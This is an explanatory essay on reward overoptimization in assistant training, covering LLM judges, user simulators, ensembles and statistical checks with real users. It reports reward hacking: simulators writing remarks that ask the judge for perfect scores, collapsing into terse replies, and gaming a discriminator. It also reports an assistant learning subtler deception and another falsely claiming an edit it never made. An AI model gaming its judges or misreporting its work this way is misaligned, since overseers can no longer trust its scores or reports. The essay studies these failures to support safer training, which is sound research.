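### Shared errors limit what averaging can do

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The sum of k errors then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing by k² gives

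error variance of the mean = r + (1 − r)/k

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If the letters' true value also has a variance of 1 and everything is normally distributed, then

share of the score gain that is real = 1 ÷ (1 + r + (1 − r)/k)

The table shows this share, followed by the expected true value of the letter that best-of-64 selection picks.

| Number of judges | Errors correlated at 0.6 | Independent errors |
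|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 1.66 | 50%, 1.66 |
| 2 | 56%, 1.75 | 67%, 1.91 |
| 5 | 60%, 1.81 | 83%, 2.14 |
| 20 | 62%, 1.84 | 95%, 2.29 |
| No limit | 62.5%, 1.85 | 100%, 2.34 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, using five judges instead of one costs five times as much and makes the chosen letter about 9% better. Adding another fifteen judges improves the letter by about 2% more.

A developer can't find r, the correlation between the judges' errors, by checking how often the judges agree, because judges also agree when they are right. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the quality scores that Gemma and Qwen gave to ordinary replies. If true value and error had equal variance, r would be only 0.18, and the real share of the gain could reach 85% with enough judges. If true value varied only a quarter as much as error, r would be 0.49, and the real share could never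 exceed 34%. A developer needs ratings from real users to know which case applies.

### What tests of ensembles have found

The best-known tests used reward models rather than simulated users. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adopted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues but used several proxies that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n selection, taking the lowest proxy score or penalizing disagreement among the proxies almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, the same methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

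Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary replies could score optimized replies very differently, which is when an ensemble is useful. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately rather than differing only in fine-tuning. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.) But even these ensembles rewarded some exploits, because all their members made similar errors.

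The two results are compatible. In the gold-model design, the proxies only have to recover another model's scores. Errors from random seeds or noisy labels tend to average out across an ensemble, but an error from the training data is likely to appear in every member.

With language-model judges, the evidence is less direct and not very encouraging. Suh and colleagues already used the mean of two judges' scores as the reward, yet training with role-play raised it without making people like the assistant more. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemma and Qwen overestimated an assistant's gain in honesty by almost the same amount, so no rule for combining their scores would have brought the estimate close to people's. However, that assistant was trained only on Gemma's scores, and one trained on both judges' scores might have turned out differently.

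### Several models or several personas?

The pretraining result suggests that judges share more errors when they share more of their training. Judges made by giving one model several personas share all of their training. Averaging the scores from an impatient Dorota, a tired Dorota and a formal Dorota may cancel out the effect of a single word in her profile, but it probably won't remove the model's general preference for long, tidy letters.

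Models from different companies are a better choice as judges, though even Gemma and Qwen made the same mistake about honesty. A program that counts words is cruder than either model, but its errors are mostly unrelated to theirs.

Disagreement between judges is useful if it shows that information about Dorota is missing. Her profile may not indicate, for example, whether she wants the letter to mention that the ward was short of staff. If the models fill that gap differently, their disagreement reflects uncertainty that asking her would resolve. But judges may also disagree for reasons that reveal nothing about her, such as a harsher scoring scale, randomness in their outputs, or a developer's instruction that one persona be impatient.

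The developer can check whether the judges' disagreement reflects uncertainty about Dorota. If it does, the judges' average should be least accurate on the letters where they disagree most. To test this, the developer needs Dorota's ratings of some letters where the judges agreed, as well as some where they disagreed. Otherwise the developer could miss the case in which every judge wrongly guesses from her job that she would like to be called a nurse.

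### Learning to write like a real user

The other approach is to make the simulated user more realistic. Developers usually start by training a language model on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues built their simulator this way, and the assistant trained against it beat the original with a 58.1% win rate among real users. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator, was trained the same way.

Human-like simulators sound natural but tend to leave out parts of their assigned goals. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, gave simulators 2,000 goals and measured how much of each goal they conveyed to an assistant. UserLM-8B conveyed 64% and Suh and colleagues' simulator 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, told to play a user, conveyed 80%, but its messages seldom passed for a person's.

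To get both qualities, Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real users' messages, then used GRPO with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulator conveys, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation at the right time. The simulator earns the naturalness point if a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, classifies its messages as probably real.

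With a fixed discriminator, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to earn nearly every naturalness point by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on a mix of new and old simulator outputs, so that it could learn to recognize any tricks the simulator had developed.

The finished simulators then faced three other detectors. A conversation passed if it fooled at least one of them.

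| Training | Conversations that passed as natural |
|---|---|
| Real users' messages only, before GRPO | 68.2% |
| GRPO without a naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| GRPO with a fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| GRPO with a language model rating naturalness | 14.0% |
| GRPO with a language model comparing real and simulated conversations | 24.5% |
| GRPO with a retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% |

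Three of the four rewards for naturalness made the simulator less natural than it was with no such reward, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law.

UserLM-2.0's own result is less impressive than the 71.8% suggests. The strictest of the three detectors, which was trained separately on each simulator's output, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 25.3% probability of being real before GRPO and 9.4% after. The average from a more general detector also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, rated the messages as more human after GRPO. If passing had required a score of at least 50% from all three detectors, at most 19% of conversations could have passed, because a larger share would have pushed the strictest detector's average above 9.4%.

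UserLM-2.0 improved more clearly at staying on task. It conveyed 88% of its goals, and 46.2% of its conversations met all the researchers' standards, up from 27.8% before GRPO but below the 80.2% for real conversations. These results are for the simulator, not for assistants trained with it.

Retraining works for naturalness because the developer already has thousands of real conversations to compare with. Retraining a judge of Dorota's satisfaction would be harder because when the assistant starts writing a new kind of letter, her old ratings don't show what she thinks of it.

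### Rewards for passing as a particular person

UserLM-2.0 imitates users in general. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained simulators to pass as specific people. A large language model saw a person's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated, and rated from 1 to 7 which was real. A 1 meant the real message was clearly the real one, and a 7 meant the simulated message looked more real. The reward was

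(min(rating, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

The researchers capped the rating at 5 because simulators in early runs had learned to seem more human to the judge than the actual humans did. But a message that the judge can't tell from the real one should get a 4, so the capped reward still favors messages that seem slightly more like the user's than the user's own messages do.

In a test, 360 participants picked the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time for chats with an assistant and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. A simulator trained only on real messages scored significantly lower on chats, at 49%. But a perfect copy would score 50%, and 57% is above that by more than the margin of error of about 5 points, so the simulator may be exaggerating whatever makes a message seem typical of its user.

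Different tests may explain why this success seems to conflict with UserLM-2.0's results, where rewards from language models made simulators less natural. People judged single messages, while UserLM-2.0's detectors read all of a user's messages and had mostly been trained to find statistical patterns that a person could easily miss. Wang and colleagues also penalized messages of unusual length, which blocks the trick that the fixed discriminator had rewarded. They still warn that a simulator could exploit blind spots in their judge.

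A simulated Dorota could also write convincingly like her but be wrong about which letter she would choose. In one version of the chat simulator, a language model estimated the overlap in content between the simulated message and what the person actually wrote at about 5%. Replacing the person's real messages with a short generated persona barely changed how human the simulator seemed. The researchers leave whether such simulators improve assistants to future work.

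### Simulators that game their own judges

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 23 tasks that involve imitating people, many of them scored by a language model. They found two kinds of exploitation.

In Sotopia, a set of simulated social encounters, the judge scored several aspects of the interaction, including the relationship between the characters. The simulator learned to add remarks to the dialogue claiming that the relationship score should be perfect, and assistants similarly learned to write text for the judge. The researchers added a language model to detect and penalize such remarks, and the detected rate fell from roughly 20–25% to nearly zero.

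This shows that a penalty can suppress an exploit the developer knows about, but the simulator may still have exploited the judge in ways the detector missed. When Williams and colleagues filtered out open deception, their assistant learned a subtler kind.

On other tasks, the judge subtracted points for every mistake it found, so the simulator learned to give minimal replies such as "I'm fine," which contain little that can be wrong. The simulator stopped collapsing into these replies after Zhou and colleagues switched to scoring with a rubric and, on some of these tasks, also rewarded replies that resembled the real ones in length and wording.

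The finished simulator, OSim-8B, did very well on the researchers' benchmark, but many of the tasks used a judge configured exactly as in training. Later results suggest this matters. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulator with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table compares its scores on difficult Sotopia encounters with those of the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-8B | OSim-8B |
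|---|---|---|
| *ODYSSIM*, with the training judge | 27.7 | 49.2 |
| *MIMESIS*, with GPT-5.5 as the judge | 58.7 | 39.1 |

OSim-8B was far ahead with the training judge but far behind with the new one. Exploiting the training judge would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that OSim-8B had learned to do so, because the two tests may have differed in other ways, such as which model played the other character.

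### Do more realistic users train better assistants?

The *MIMESIS* paper trains an assistant with its own simulator, also called MIMESIS. The simulator learned from real conversations, including about 2,000 in which people had reported their private thoughts about the assistant's replies. From these the researchers identified 13 common habits that make users harder to serve, and they used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator to show them. The most common habit, making up 41% of the examples, was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned. The larger version of MIMESIS narrowly led the OdysSim benchmark with 65.7 points, but GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and the test.

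Measuring how often an assistant succeeds with a simulated customer relies less on a judge. On tau-bench, Phan and colleagues report that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and 82% to 84% with three leading commercial models playing the customer. Across tasks of different difficulty, success rates with MIMESIS as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 7 points, compared with 19 points when GPT-5.5 played the customer. However, the real and simulated customers may not have dealt with the same assistant, because *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reported the same 63.6% for an assistant based on GPT-5.2.

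The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on interactive tasks, once with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and once with MIMESIS. They tested both resulting assistants with nine simulated users not used in training. Training with MIMESIS gave a higher average score with each of the nine, raising the overall mean from 26.1 to 29.5.

The improvement varied by task. Averaged over the nine users, scores rose from about 6 to 21 on FunctionGym, one of the eight kinds of task, but stayed at 26.8 on TurtleGym, another of the eight. On customer-service tasks from tau-bench, they rose only from 14.1 to 15.6. MIMESIS's variety may have helped as much as its realism, since LOGIGEN's assistants also did better with a new simulator after training with a customer whose wording varied more.

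All nine test users in this comparison were language models, and in Suh and colleagues' experiments, tests with unfamiliar simulators overstated the benefit of training. The consistent gains make MIMESIS a promising training partner, but they don't show that real users would notice the difference.

A realistic simulator can also overdo a trait. In one tau-bench task, the customer is reluctant to share information. The human playing him asked why the assistant needed his name and ZIP code, then gave them. In the same role, GPT-5.5 gave the details at once, while the larger version of MIMESIS refused to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer. If a simulated Dorota took her dislike of lectures that far, she might reject any letter that admitted a mistake.

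Greater realism can make a simulated user easier to deceive. In another example, an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas, but it had not added any. The real user thanked it and said the explanation sounded great. MIMESIS also thanked the assistant, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS imitated the user best, but an assistant trained to please it would learn that false explanations are welcome.

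## How should real users be consulted, and how often?

Developers should ask real users to compare the current assistant with an earlier version whenever training has changed it substantially, rather than on fixed dates. A few hundred comparisons can reveal a clear change in what users as a group prefer, but detecting a small change takes thousands. Even a large check can miss harm to someone with unusual tastes.

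### A check, step by step

The developer saves a copy of the assistant, called a checkpoint, and leaves it unchanged while people rate it. Users make their own requests, see two replies to each, one from the checkpoint and one from an older version, and pick the one they prefer without knowing which is which. Suh and colleagues gave participants a practice round first and put the replies in random positions, so that a habit of picking the left one couldn't favor either assistant.

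Suppose the judge scores the same pairs and prefers the new letter in 80% of them. If users prefer it about as often, training can continue. If they prefer it in 58% of pairs, the assistant has improved but the judge overestimates the gain, so the next check should come sooner. If users are evenly split, the higher scores no longer reflect an improvement for them, and the developer should retrain the judge before training the assistant further. If users prefer the old letters, the developer should stop and return to the last version that passed. Passing shows only that users approve of the new version, and approval can rise while users are served worse.

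The developer can also count how often the judge and the user pick the same letter, but shouldn't expect a figure near 100%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language-model judge matched people's choices in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between assistants. A drop in agreement from its pre-training level is more informative than the agreement rate itself.

The choice of older version to show users also matters. Suppose users choose each new version over the previous one 48% of the time, a loss too small for most checks to detect. After five such steps, they would choose the latest version over the original only about 40% of the time, if their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Some comparisons should therefore pair the latest version with the original.

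### How many choices a check needs

Researchers often plan a test so that it has a 5% chance of reporting a preference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting one that does. For a comparison of two assistants, this requires roughly

number of choices ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally good replies.

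| True win rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 20 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 58% | about 300 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving a preference rate's difference from 50% quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. Small differences are hard to detect even on large public leaderboards. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

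These numbers assume independent choices. If 15 people make 20 choices each, the 300 choices mostly reflect those 15 people's preferences. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, all 300 provide only about as much information as 60 independent choices. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants from at least 90 people, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations instead of single choices.

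Dorota's choices alone can reveal only a strong preference. If she makes 20 choices, she must pick the same assistant at least 15 times for the result to be significant. A preference of 80 to 20 would pass this test about 80% of the time, but a preference of 58 to 42 would pass only about 9% of the time. The developer therefore has to pool choices from many users to detect small losses.

Pooling all users' choices can hide harm to unusual users. Suppose 95% of users choose the new letters 60% of the time, and the other 5%, who, like Dorota, want very short letters, choose them 10% of the time. The overall win rate is 57.5%, so the assistant will probably pass. Among 300 choices from different people, about 15 would come from the smaller group, which is enough to reveal the problem, but only if the developer looks at those users separately.

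Testing every user separately produces false alarms. If 1,000 users with no real preference made 20 choices each, about 20 of them would appear to prefer the old assistant. A better approach is to choose a few groups to test in advance, such as people who asked for short replies, and to ask any individual who seems dissatisfied to make more choices before acting on the result.

### Correcting many simulated choices with a few real ones

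The judge can choose between thousands of pairs at little cost, but its choices are biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human choices to correct that bias. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + average of (user's choice − judge's choice) on the pairs that users saw

where a choice counts as 1 for the new letter and 0 for the old one. Suppose the judge prefers the new letter in 80% of 2,000 pairs. Users see a random 300 of these and choose the new letter in 54%, while the judge chose it in 81% of the same 300. The corrected win rate is 80 + (54 − 81) = 53%. The result is slightly below the users' own 54% because the judge found this sample a little more favorable to the new letters than the full set.

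The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. For that, the judge has to predict which pairs users will decide differently from the average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the users' choices, n the number of human choices and N the number of additional simulated ones, then

largest possible reduction in variance = ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N)

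If a simulated judge and real people each pick both sides equally often, a judge that matches people 68% of the time has a correlation of about 0.37 with them. Adding even unlimited simulated choices to the human ones would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 13%, so a check that needed 300 human choices would still need about 260.

To get this reduction, the developer has to give the judge's choices a smaller weight, which the full method calculates from the data. With the simple formula above, this judge would make the estimate about 27% more variable than the users' choices alone. When both sets of choices vary equally, the simple formula helps only if their correlation is above 0.5, which means agreement on at least three pairs in four.

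Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a more favorable example. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in people's ratings (a correlation of 0.84), then adding 2,000 simulated ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed to 65. More simulated ratings could never reduce it below 60. If the judge explains none of the variation, the study still needs all 200 human ratings.

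Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. For Dorota's judge, that might mean more ratings of letters that assign blame and fewer of letters that only correct a date. The savings are at most about 13% in Kim's examples.

A developer who adjusts the selection as results come in has to record the probability of showing each pair. A choice about a pair with a 1 in 10 chance of appearing then counts ten times as much as one about a pair that was certain to appear. Sargent and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to this case and report savings of up to 53% in evaluation costs in synthetic tests. They also prove that some random selection has to continue unless the judge is perfect, so a developer can't stop asking about a kind of letter just because the judge seems to have it right.

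### How much can simulated people save?

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this with digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They reconstructed 12 comparisons from behavioral experiments, most about well-known biases in judgment. For each one, they checked whether people whose answers were unusually high or low for their experimental condition had twins who deviated in the same direction. The median correlation was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%.

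The twins sometimes predicted the average well without predicting individuals at all. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes people's answers, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But the correlation between individuals' answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

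The researchers then asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. This requires a squared correlation above 0.10, or a correlation of about 0.32. At the original sample sizes, the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 500 trials for each of the 12 comparisons.

A second test was more favorable to the simulations, because it covered political attitudes and the models were given each person's party. Among six models, the highest average correlation was 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. Human answers were much more useful for correcting the average. With answers from 25 people, the average error of GPT-4.1-mini's estimates fell from 46.6 points to 15.0, and with 500 it fell to 3.5.

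A simulated judge that rates letters may do better than these twins. If its ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, like the one in SimulatorArena, it could nearly halve the number of human ratings needed. But a developer shouldn't plan on that reduction before measuring the correlation on the assistant's current replies.

### Why old ratings stop working

A judge's average error depends on what the assistant writes. In the earlier example with three letters, the judge overrated only one, the letter that keeps mentioning nursing, by 7 points. The original assistant wrote that letter 1% of the time, so the judge's scores were too high by 0.07 points on average. After training with a weak KL penalty, the assistant wrote it 64% of the time, and the average error was 4.5 points. A developer who used ratings of the original assistant's letters to correct the new average score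 of 8.26 would report 8.19, although the true average was 3.75.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured a similar decline in an image generator trained to score well with a frozen judge. They used three automated scorers in place of human raters. The correlation between the judge and these scorers on the generator's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point.

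The researchers also tried updating the judge on current images that it had labeled itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Updating a judge on new replies is therefore not enough if the judge labels them itself, and for letters, users should provide the labels.

### When to check

A monthly check could easily come too late. Han and colleagues needed only one to two days to train each version of their chatbot, so a developer working at that speed could produce a dozen versions between two checks. But if the assistant hardly changed for two months, the second check would waste users' time.

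The KL divergence from the original assistant is a better guide to when to consult real users. Gao and colleagues' curves depend on its square root, so one reasonable plan is to run a check each time the square root has grown by a fixed amount. Without a KL penalty, the checks are then a roughly constant number of training steps apart. With a strong penalty, they become less frequent as the divergence grows more slowly.

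Some evidence suggests that very frequent updates are wasteful. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior and tried refreshing the training labels as the models changed. After about 250 steps, the models had changed too little for new labels to matter, and refreshing them added 25% to 60% to the training time without improving the results.

KL divergence is an average, so it can miss a change that affects few users, like the assistant starting to give bad advice to one user in 50. The developer should therefore also run an extra check with real users when a cheaper test, such as a second judge, gives an early warning.

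Chen and Pan tested a trigger of this kind. Their system compared a locked copy of the judge with one that kept changing during training, and called on the outside scorers when the two disagreed most. This worked better than scoring at a fixed rate with the same number of outside scores, and the advantage grew as that number shrank. Since the outside scorers were programs, the result supports consulting scorers when the two copies disagree most, but doesn't show how many human ratings this would save.

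Users can change even when the assistant doesn't, so occasional checks with them should continue after training has ended. If Dorota becomes a ward manager, for example, she may start to want longer letters. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that an assistant that never uses feedback on its actions keeps making mistakes at a constant rate after such a change. If it updates after its first mistake, the number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes.

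### Retraining the judge on fresh ratings

When a check shows that the judge has become unreliable, the developer can collect choices between the assistant's current replies, retrain the judge on them, and optimize the assistant again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. In each round, the current assistant answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a gold model chose the better answer in each pair, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model on these choices and optimized the assistant against it with PPO.

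In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the assistant restarted from its original version in every round, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. The improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained whatever the researchers tried.

Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the assistant from its original version each round was also much safer than continuing from the latest one, because overoptimized assistants were hard to repair and often got worse if they simply continued training.

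Dorota's developer should therefore keep her old choices when adding new ones, and retrain from the original assistant instead of correcting one that has learned to blame managers. The experiment used small models and no human raters, so it is weak evidence of how many rounds real users would need. It also used 1,000 new comparisons per round, far more than Dorota would provide. Choices from many users could correct the errors that their judges share, such as a preference for long letters, so that Dorota's few choices could be used for what is particular to her.

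The simulated user may need retraining too, because real users may respond to the new assistant in ways that don't appear in conversations with the old one. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly as one solution.

### Who answers, and how carefully

People who volunteer a rating can differ from those who don't. Suppose only 45% of users prefer the new letters, but those users are twice as likely to respond as the rest. Then 62% of responses will favor the new letters. Collecting more responses shrinks the margin of error but leaves the result at 62%.

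The hearts that users occasionally give Meta's chatbot are an extreme case. Han and colleagues found that they cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so we can learn little from them about someone who uses the chatbot to check a dosage.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of users ignoring requests for ratings. Kim's guarantee depends on the developer controlling which items get a human rating, and the developer loses some of that control when users don't respond. The developer can invite randomly chosen users, pay them, send reminders, and compare those who answered early with those who needed a reminder. If the two groups prefer different assistants, the users who never answered may have different preferences too.

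Tired users cause a different error, though none of the studies described here measured it. Fatigue would probably make some choices random. If users really prefer the new letters 58% of the time but make a quarter of their choices at random, the observed win rate falls to 56%, and the check needs about 540 choices instead of 300. When tired, Dorota might also start choosing whichever letter looks shorter, which would bias the result even if the letters' positions were randomized. The developer can keep sessions short, repeat an early pair near the end with the positions swapped, and trust the later choices less if many users change their minds.

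### When the check becomes a target

A check with real users can suffer from the same winner's curse as a judge. Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints with the original, using 300 choices from different users for each, and none is actually better. There is still about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. By luck alone, the best-looking checkpoint will have a win rate of about 55% on average.

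A stricter threshold reduces this risk. A developer who plans five checks can test each at the 1% level instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false result to 5% or less. Detecting a 58% win rate then takes about 450 choices per check instead of 300. The developer should also use new requests each time, because an assistant can improve on a familiar set without improving elsewhere.

A developer has to hold back some of the choices users make, because those used to retrain a judge can't also show whether the retraining worked. The same applies to a model that predicts users' reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using their model, together with other tests, to block releases that would receive fewer hearts. But once they had used it as a reward, a high score from it was no longer good evidence that a new version was ready, as the chatbot's unwanted goodbyes showed.

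For the final decision, the developer can reserve a group of users whose choices aren't used in training or checkpoint selection. These users compare the finished assistant with the original once. If the assistant fails and the developer goes back to training, the next final check needs new users.
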